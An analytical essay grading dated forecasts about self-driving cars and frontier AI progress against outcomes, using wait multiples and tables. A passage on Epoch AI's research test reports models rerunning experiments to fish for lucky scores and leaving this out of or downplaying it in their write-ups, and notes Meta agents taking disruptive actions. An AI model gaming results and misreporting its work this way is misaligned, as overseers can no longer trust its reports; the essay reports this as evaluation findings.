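| GM, November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise runs a large robotaxi service in 2019 | End of 2019 | Late: Cruise charged for driverless rides from June 2022, on a small scale | 2.2 | Company announcement |
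| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis in the first two years of production, from 2020 | End of 2022 | Unmet | 1.8 so far | Company announcement |

Three of the 16 predictions came true on time (19%), four came true late and nine are still unmet. Nine of the 16 have taken at least 1.8 times as long as promised, so the median must be at least 1.8 times the promised wait. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median is 2.2 times, but it is shaky because only three predictions were still unmet and still in the calculation at that point.

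All three successful predictions were loose and would have counted as correct whichever company built the car. Brin and Pratt allowed ten years, and Marchionne said only that self-driving cars "could" be on the road. No company in the table delivered its own promised product on time. Honda was only about two months late, but it leased out just 100 of the cars, and their system took over only in slow traffic on expressways.

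Some of these verdicts depend on the test used. Waymo began giving selected members of the public rides in Phoenix in April 2017, with an employee behind the wheel, and a scorer who counted those rides would mark Brin's shorter forecast correct. A scorer who took "commercially available" to mean that people could buy the car would mark his longer one wrong. Nissan would do better if Level 2 systems counted. In *Carlos Ghosn outlines launch timetable for Autonomous Drive technologies*, Nissan promised a car that could handle traffic jams by the end of 2016, one that could change lanes in 2018, and one that could cross junctions before the end of the decade. It sold a system that steered within one lane in 2016 and a hands-off, multi-lane one in 2019, but both required the driver to keep watching the road.

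*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review which found that no prediction about Levels 3 to 5 had been met by September 2022, and that companies and investors had been more optimistic than policymakers and researchers. The results in the table are also poor, but slightly better because the table gives credit for vague predictions that a taxi service in one city was enough to fulfil.

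Nine of the 16 deadlines fell in 2020 or 2021, but the companies watched one another and sometimes worked together, so these weren't independent estimates. The agreement was also fairly new. Fortune reported in October 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away. If that meant a car for sale that needs no driver, they have been right so far. But a regulator who surveyed the industry a year later would have heard a much earlier date from nearly everyone.

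Some of the dates were targets, so missing them doesn't prove that the speakers were overconfident. ITPro's *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020* reported that Urmson was urging his team to finish before his son's driving test, which was due in four and a half years. Samuelsson called Volvo's date an "ambition".

### Musk's statements since 2013

Musk has made 37 dated statements about self-driving Teslas since September 2013, counting every repetition and including the robotaxi forecast of April 2019. Three are still pending. Of the other 34, three came true, three came partly true and 28 failed. His hit rate is 9%, or 13% with half credit for the partial successes.

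Two of the hits were production dates for the Cybercab. The third was a promise in June 2025 that a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28. One did, over about 15 miles. The partial hits were forecasts of the launch of Autopilot on highways in 2015, the wide release of Full Self-Driving as a supervised system in 2022, and the Austin robotaxi service, which opened in June 2025 as promised but with human monitors in the cars.

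One might expect forecasts made a few weeks or months ahead to be more accurate than those made years ahead, since the speaker can see most of the remaining work.

| Time promised | Statements | Came true | Partly true | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months or less | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Seven to 12 months | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| More than a year | 14 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Musk's shortest forecasts did better than his longer ones, at two in 11 against one in 23, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The subject of the forecast seems to matter more. In February 2018 he said a Tesla would probably be able to cross the United States by itself within three months, or six "at the outside". In July 2020 he was confident that Tesla would have the basics of Level 5 that year. Both forecasts failed, as did every other short forecast that software would be ready for the public to use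 unsupervised. The closest was his statement in September 2025 that the robotaxis should have no safety driver by the end of the year. Tesla announced its first rides without a monitor three weeks after that deadline, for a wait multiple of about 1.2.

Waymo's short-term forecasts have done much better. Brooks records that it promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. It then promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) includes all five in a 1 September list of its operating areas. But a short deadline is much more believable when the company has done the same thing before, and Waymo was already running driverless taxis elsewhere when it made these promises. That makes them closer to product announcements than to forecasts of a new ability.

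Most of Musk's 28 failed forecasts repeat one claim, that a Tesla would soon drive itself without supervision. In October 2014 he predicted that people would be able to sleep in the car on the way to their destination, and the press reported this as a forecast for 2023, nine years away. A year later he expected full autonomy in about three years, and in December 2015 he expected it in about two.

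Tesla was still selling Full Self-Driving to car owners as a supervised system in July 2026. Musk's wait multiple so far is just 1.3 if only the first statement of a claim counts, but 5.5 if counted from December 2015. The first figure is a fairer measure for a regulator who began preparing in 2014, but it doesn't show how much worse Musk's forecasts became.

The three pending forecasts are due on 31 December 2026. Musk predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026, that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet, and that Tesla would have autonomous vehicles in a quarter to a half of the United States. In October Tesla moved the date for owners' cars to 2027. The other two forecasts also look certain to fail.

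### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo said in October 2026 that it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, said it operated in 15 major American cities. Counts vary with how people divide up metropolitan areas. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities and Herger counted 13.

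About 70% of Waymo's rides are in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) reports state Public Utilities Commission data showing about 357,000 rides a week there in September, up 50% in a year. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert 2026).

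Even so, Waymo is far short of its plans from 2018. Herger reproduces estimates by Bloomberg that put more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in some of the newer cities. The minimum figures add up to about 3,600 cars. Waymo had planned for up to 20,000 Jaguars, and two months after announcing them it agreed to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans as well. It thought the Jaguars alone might provide a million trips a day. At 500,000 rides a week, the whole fleet provides about 71,000. (The words "up to" make these plans hard to fail on a literal reading, but anyone estimating traffic in 2018 would have taken the numbers seriously.)

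The business also loses money. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other companies, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California that quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

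Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base than Waymo's. By late 2026 it was running cars without a supervisor inside in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, while its cars in the San Francisco area still had a safety driver. It covered 690 square miles in Austin but only 24 around Tampa and 26 in Orlando. Its robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo by August. On 10 November Tesla passed Waymo in driverless cars registered in Texas, by 1,302 to 1,297, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

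Few other American companies are left. Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about it. GM suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026.

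The technology came years late, mostly from one company, and in a narrower form than people had expected. Ghosn, Urmson and Samuelsson meant cars that people would own. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" used to suggest a family car that would go wherever its owner told it to, and now means a taxi service. In 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that his company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" and, according to Emerj, said that their uses would be narrow and geofenced "because the problem is so complex".

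### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Brooks, who has no self-driving company to promote, published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He expected driverless taxis in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. In his January 2026 review, he concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

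His forecasts of the number of cities have been much more accurate than the companies'. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 and passed ten in 2026. It has about 15, and would have to more than triple that by the end of 2027 to prove his forecast about 50 cities wrong.

However, the format of Brooks's predictions helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so someone who chose very late years would have a perfect record. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share was 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, and he says he was far too optimistic, yet the prediction as he worded it is coming true.

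Brooks's one serious miss is the taxi service he forecast for no earlier than 2032, and he avoids counting it as a miss only by excluding cars that get remote help. This test is stricter than the SAE scale, but Brooks argues that the companies promised cars that needed no such help, and that the cost of the helpers will determine whether the business can ever be profitable.

Brooks wrote that the companies don't advertise how often their cars need help, but that people believed it was every few miles. The California data suggest that Waymo's cars need it much less often. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, and four per 100 rides. The true figure may be higher if staff also advise cars that haven't stopped, but one remote worker could still look after many cars. Waymo has a driverless taxi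 in the ordinary sense of the term, and Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic.

His case is stronger when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked a human to confirm, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. A city's emergency planners worry most about days like that, and they can learn little about them from an average rate of assistance.

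Brooks has also been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he judged that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that taxis without steering wheels were years away from realistic deployment. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Cybercabs that September, which shows that even a sceptic with no product to sell can give regulators a date that is too late.

### Why the cars came late

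No experiment can establish what caused the delay, but the companies' own explanations and the cars' remaining failures suggest some likely technical causes. One is the number of unusual situations, or edge cases, that a car has to handle. Duboz and colleagues list these among the main difficulties in developing Levels 4 and 5.

In November 2025, a lorry stopped on the steep, narrow street outside Brooks's house with a nine-foot load sticking out behind it, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back away, but it tried twice more to pass before turning round, probably on instructions from a human. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation and gone another way.

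Each kind of edge case may be very rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles on average. It will then meet some edge case every 1,000 miles. Yet after a million miles of testing, its engineers will have seen fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if they fixed everything that went wrong in testing, most of the problems would remain, and the engineers wouldn't know what they were.

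This also makes a demonstration a poor guide to a finishing date. When Nissan promised its self-driving cars in 2013, it was already demonstrating a prototype that it said could follow a highway, change lanes and avoid collisions without a map. Google was further ahead. In 2012 its cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a human having to step in for safety, but Brin said this was "not good enough", according to the Mountain View Voice. Musk also understood the problem. In 2017 he said that nobody should be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand, yet in the same answer he predicted that drivers would be able to sleep in about two years.

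Even a car that is safe enough needs a long time to prove it. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 of them die on the roads, which is roughly one death per 80 million miles. If deaths happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is:

**Chance of no deaths = e^(−rm)**

This falls to 5% when rm is about 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive around 240 million miles without a death before its developer could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo took until 2026 to cover 200 million miles. Lesser crashes are much more common and provide evidence sooner. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported six collisions per million miles in California, where the regulator counts even the slightest contact. But a low rate of minor collisions doesn't establish how often a car will kill someone.

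Companies that took safety validation seriously had to delay. According to Emerj, when Cruise gave up on its 2019 launch, its chief executive, Dan Ammann, said it needed many more miles of testing to validate the cars' safety in San Francisco. The forecasts had apparently allowed time to build the system but too little to test whether it was safe.

A company then has to repeat some of the work in each new place. Waymo had human drivers take its cars around the towns south of San Francisco before it offered driverless rides there. It usually admits a limited group of riders before opening to everyone. Waymo took its first public riders in San Diego and Tampa at the beginning of September 2026, and its *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone there could hail a car. Getting permission can also take time. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties in mid-August,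 and Waymo said it would move into them gradually.

This last delay is shrinking as Waymo gains experience. Waymo was in three cities at the start of 2025, five at the end of that year and about 15 by October 2026. The wait multiples in the table mostly measure how long companies took to get a driverless car working, so a regulator who used them to predict when a working service will spread would probably pick too late a date.

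## Scoring the frontier AI companies

Nearly all the carmakers promised the same kind of product too soon, whereas AI companies have forecast many different abilities, predicting some too early and others too late. Their leaders expected AI agents to change how companies work in 2025, which was too early for almost everything except programming. They were too cautious about mathematics. OpenAI expected AI to make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, but in September 2026 it published an AI solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

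### Twelve predictions since 2022

jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong who grades a list of AI predictions every year, records the wording of five of the forecasts below: Musk's, Anthropic's, one by the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser, and OpenAI's two about discoveries. Altman's words on agents appear in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), Amodei's on code in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), and Amodei's on software engineers in Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*. Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made theirs on podcasts, and Amodei gave his warning about biological weapons to a Senate subcommittee.

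As with the carmakers, a forecast that names only a year has a deadline of 31 December that year, and a repeated claim doesn't get its own row. If the speaker gave a range, the deadline is the later end.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Wait multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, Meta, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | None | Wrong: GPT-4 could explain this in March 2023 | None |
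| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, July 2023 | AI could enable many more people to carry out biological attacks in two to three years | July 2026 | Met in May 2025, if the companies' precautions count | 0.6 |
| Elon Musk, xAI, March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | 1.5 so far |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met, mainly in software | 1.0 in software |
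| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | An AI that works as a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed | Over 1 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, though some Anthropic teams were there by October 2025 | 1.2 at best |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Mid-2027, read generously | Open | 0.8 so far |
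| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, September 2025 | Models can work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | End of June 2026 | Met in February 2026, at a 50% success rate | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | End of September 2026 | Met on 6 September, by OpenAI's own measurements | 0.9 |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met by August 2026 | 0.7 at most |
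| OpenAI, same statement | "More significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | End of 2028 | Met in September 2026 | 0.3 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most of software engineers' work in six to 12 months | January 2027 | Open | 0.9 so far |

Two of the 12 forecasts are still open. Of the other ten, five came true on time, one came partly true and four were wrong. That is much better than the carmakers' three out of 16, but it isn't a fair estimate of how often AI companies are right. These are mostly well-known claims, and anyone choosing them in December 2026 already knew how most had turned out. OpenAI made three of the five successful predictions and graded one of those itself.

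The date of the forecast seems to matter. All three settled predictions from early 2025 were at least partly too early, while all four from the autumn came true. The autumn forecasts benefited from very quick AI progress in 2026. They were also more modest, since making a "very small discovery" is much easier for an AI than doing the work of a mid-level engineer.

OpenAI's forecast about significant discoveries counts as a hit, but it could still have misled a regulator. A regulator who planned around 2028 would have had less than a year to prepare instead of at least two.

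### Code, agents and engineers

On 10 March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he missed his deadline, and both jessicata and AI Forecast Ledger mark him wrong. It's hard to say whether or when the industry reached 90%, because there is no agreed way to count. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, but then decided that Amodei was "only wrong insofar as his remarks were too facile".

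Amodei's forecast was more accurate if he meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but questioning by Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, revealed that it hadn't come true across all of Anthropic. In January 2026 the company put the overall share of its code written by AI at 70 to 90%. So some teams reached the forecast level about a month late, and the company as a whole was at least four months late.

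The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it is doing, even when the count is accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out in late 2025 that Claude was probably writing most of the code Anthropic committed, yet Anthropic's employees said it made them only 20 to 40% faster. A legislator who heard that AI would write 90% of code might well have expected a much bigger change.

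Altman's forecast about agents depended on coding agents' skills extending to other kinds of work. Newport explains in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that these agents had become impressively good at multi-step problems, so it seemed natural to expect the same elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that covers AI, people in the industry hoped that training models on easily checked subjects such as mathematics and coding would also make them better at messier tasks. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening.

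In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. At the end of 2025, the best models could complete programming tasks that take a person about six hours, but only half the time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report from August 2026 on Meta's abandoned plan to become "AI-native", which included cutting some teams by 60%. The company's AI agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

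In April 2025, Zuckerberg predicted more cautiously that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding agents within 12 to 18 months, a forecast that only Meta can check.

Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 is difficult to grade because AI's abilities are so uneven. jessicata calls it "mostly false". By 2026 AI could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but nobody had shown that it could organise a wedding. Musk moved the date in 2025, when he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He had used the same phrase when he predicted the million robotaxis. The deadline for his new forecast is 31 December 2026.

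### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built its automated research intern on time. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself. The definition required the system only to complete well-defined tasks, some of them a few days long, under human direction.

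Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. They were asking each other for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. This suggests that the agents are useful, but a company could use agents this heavily even if they weren't as good as an intern.

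The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success generally became more common between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, research lead Tejal Patwardhan said the models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

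A month after OpenAI's announcement, the research organisation Epoch AI published a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models were asked to invent a method for training AI after its initial training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 hours on AI chips, no internet access and no further help.

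OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for that and excluding improvements that came only from repeated runs. Sol also seemed to have copied older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a useless method looked better by luck. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

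Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the technique in training, but neither matched the original. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique without crediting it.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how agents attempted two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

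None of this shows that OpenAI's announcement was false. An intern works on a task that someone else has defined, with a supervisor to correct mistakes, while Epoch AI's agents had to choose an idea and pursue it alone. The two models in the main experiment were also older than the best ones OpenAI had in September. OpenAI met the target as written, but the target was easy to meet. It had no required success rate and no limit on human help, so a system that managed a few multi-day tasks with frequent corrections would qualify.

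Epoch AI's findings cast doubt on OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, because that figure would include any time agents spent rerunning experiments to get a lucky score. If agents also write misleading reports, a person has to check their results, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system has to advance the field under human supervision, which is much closer to what Epoch AI tested.

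### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing an AI action plan. Anthropic's blog post about the recommendations said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but the submission itself said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Both drew on Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

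Greenblatt compared these versions in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and took the forecast to mean a probability of about 50%. He also gave Anthropic some credit for publishing a date, which he thought no other AI company had officially done. To make the forecast testable, he worked out what powerful AI would have to be able to do if it matched Amodei's description:

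- carry out AI research and development with almost no human help, at least about as fast as people would have done it
- do nearly all the scientific research work that people can do remotely, within any one company, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The forecast fails if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt considers the first the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. The abilities only have to exist, so a system that a company kept secret would count.

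He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because of a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The trend pointed to time horizons of about 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. He also expected tasks inside AI companies to be harder for models than METR's tasks, and thought that even full automation of engineering might come a year or more before powerful AI.

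Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to infer what would probably have to happen before then.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Those that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
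| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Much larger | Nearly all research engineering |

He expected December 2026 to look like the first row, but progress was faster. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives METR's 50% time horizon for the best model as about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but METR made the measurements.) Models reached three hours at 80% reliability in April 2026, eight months ahead of the trend. In Anthropic's surveys, its staff estimated that AI had sped up their coding fourfold by mid-2026. That is ahead of the table, although people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and coding is only part of an engineer's job.

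Other evidence shows progress well behind Anthropic's timetable. In September, OpenAI's models were completing a little over a third of day-long research tasks unaided. Research may be harder than engineering, but this is still below the level in the March row. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance of DeepMind reporting by the end of 2027 that it has crossed one at about 31%.

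The best evidence for Anthropic's forecast comes from mathematics. Amodei's description of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In this field, AI clearly reached the level Anthropic predicted, and did so before the deadline.

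Outside mathematics, the case is much weaker. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards Epoch applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A system that could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs should score far higher.

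One reader of jessicata's list suggested an easier test. Anthropic wrote of systems that can reason through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, whereas a discovery worth a Nobel Prize takes years. By that test, AI only has to match what a Nobel laureate could do in about a week, and it may be close to that in several sciences. But Anthropic also described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and a government hearing that would expect something much closer to Greenblatt's version.

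As of December 2026, the forecast remains open but looks likely to fail under Greenblatt's test, since AI would have to take over AI research within seven months. A miss alone would not discredit Anthropic, because forecasts made at 50% should fail half the time. If the forecast fails, Greenblatt's Brier score will be 0.004 for his 6%, and Anthropic's will be 0.25. If powerful AI does arrive in time, Anthropic's score will still be 0.25, but Greenblatt's will be 0.88.

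The size of the miss would matter more to a regulator. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2028, Anthropic's wait multiple would be about 1.6, lower than for most of the carmakers' forecasts. A government that had started work in March 2025 would have welcomed the extra 18 months.

### A warning about biological weapons

Amodei warned the Senate in July 2023 that extrapolating from the systems of the day to those expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He said many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack.

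Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "high" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions came about two years after the testimony, at the early end of Amodei's range.

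These assessments are imperfect evidence, because the companies were judging their own models and one of them had issued the warning. But outside forecasters had expected less of the models. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025. Many argued that a model was unlikely to come up with a truly novel threat. The other way a model could reach the threshold was by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. The forecasters didn't expect that either, but Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have done it.

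Amodei warned about what AI could make possible, so the absence of a large attack doesn't refute his warning. But he gave no probability, so there is no estimate of the size of the risk to check.

Some warnings came too early. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought that AI capable of causing an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive in 2025. jessicata found no strong sign that it had and graded the forecast as likely false.

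### Yann LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, repeatedly argued that large language models could not lead to human-level intelligence. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months later, could explain it easily.

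Predictions that something will never happen are hard to score because they can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right. A tracker that counts only settled predictions will therefore include a sceptic's failures and omit the claims that are holding up, such as LeCun's broader argument. In March 2025, the month of Anthropic's submission, he said there was no way that making language models bigger would produce human-level AI within two years, and he scoffed at the idea of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He has a good chance of being right in March 2027, although both sides might claim victory, since today's models also learn by trial and error and use tools.

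LeCun's example shows the danger of turning a general doubt into a specific limit. A regulator who accepted his wider view might have been right to expect human-level AI to take longer, but would have been proved wrong almost at once if they had also concluded that language models would never understand simple physical events.

### How forecasters and researchers did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI timelines for years, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that most outsiders did worse than the developers, which gives regulators a reason not to simply ignore developers' forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it.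 Company leaders were "mostly" the only group that was too optimistic, and only by a little.

Many of Todd's figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. He joined the panel in August 2025. The table also includes some results from the survey that Epoch AI analysed and from a survey of AI researchers that Todd cites.

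| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 | 40% (median of the 421) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above LEAP's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
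| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (median of the 421) | $30.4 billion |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

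The researchers' forecast was the least accurate. They expected the result to take about 30 years and it took less than two, a wait multiple of about 0.06. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who anticipated it. He predicted in 2025 that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, a forecast the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

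Researchers have not always been so pessimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 experts and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% confidence range: they expected AI to have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. Later surveys were less accurate as progress sped up. In 2023 almost 3,000 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download an open-source language model and fine-tune it without help, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. By 2026 the agents in Epoch AI's experiment were running much more complicated training projects alone, though they discovered little.

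Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When a system improves at a steady rate, its score can double at regular intervals while it is low. After a rise from 2% to 4%, he should therefore have expected 10% to become 20%, but he had expected about 12%.

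People who specialise in AI forecasting did better, though they overestimated some results and underestimated others. The 421 respondents to Epoch AI's survey were close on FrontierMath but too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which they expected 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test, where they forecast 62% and the actual score was 82%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the share who did.

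Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten new forecasts in January 2026 and graded them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). She found that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal that year, and judged that it had already done so in spirit because AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions. She was certain that AI could not yet plan a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish.

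### Were company leaders only slightly early?

Todd summarised the leaders' record with a rule: assume that what they said would happen in six months will happen in six to 18 months. That is a wait multiple of 1 to 3.

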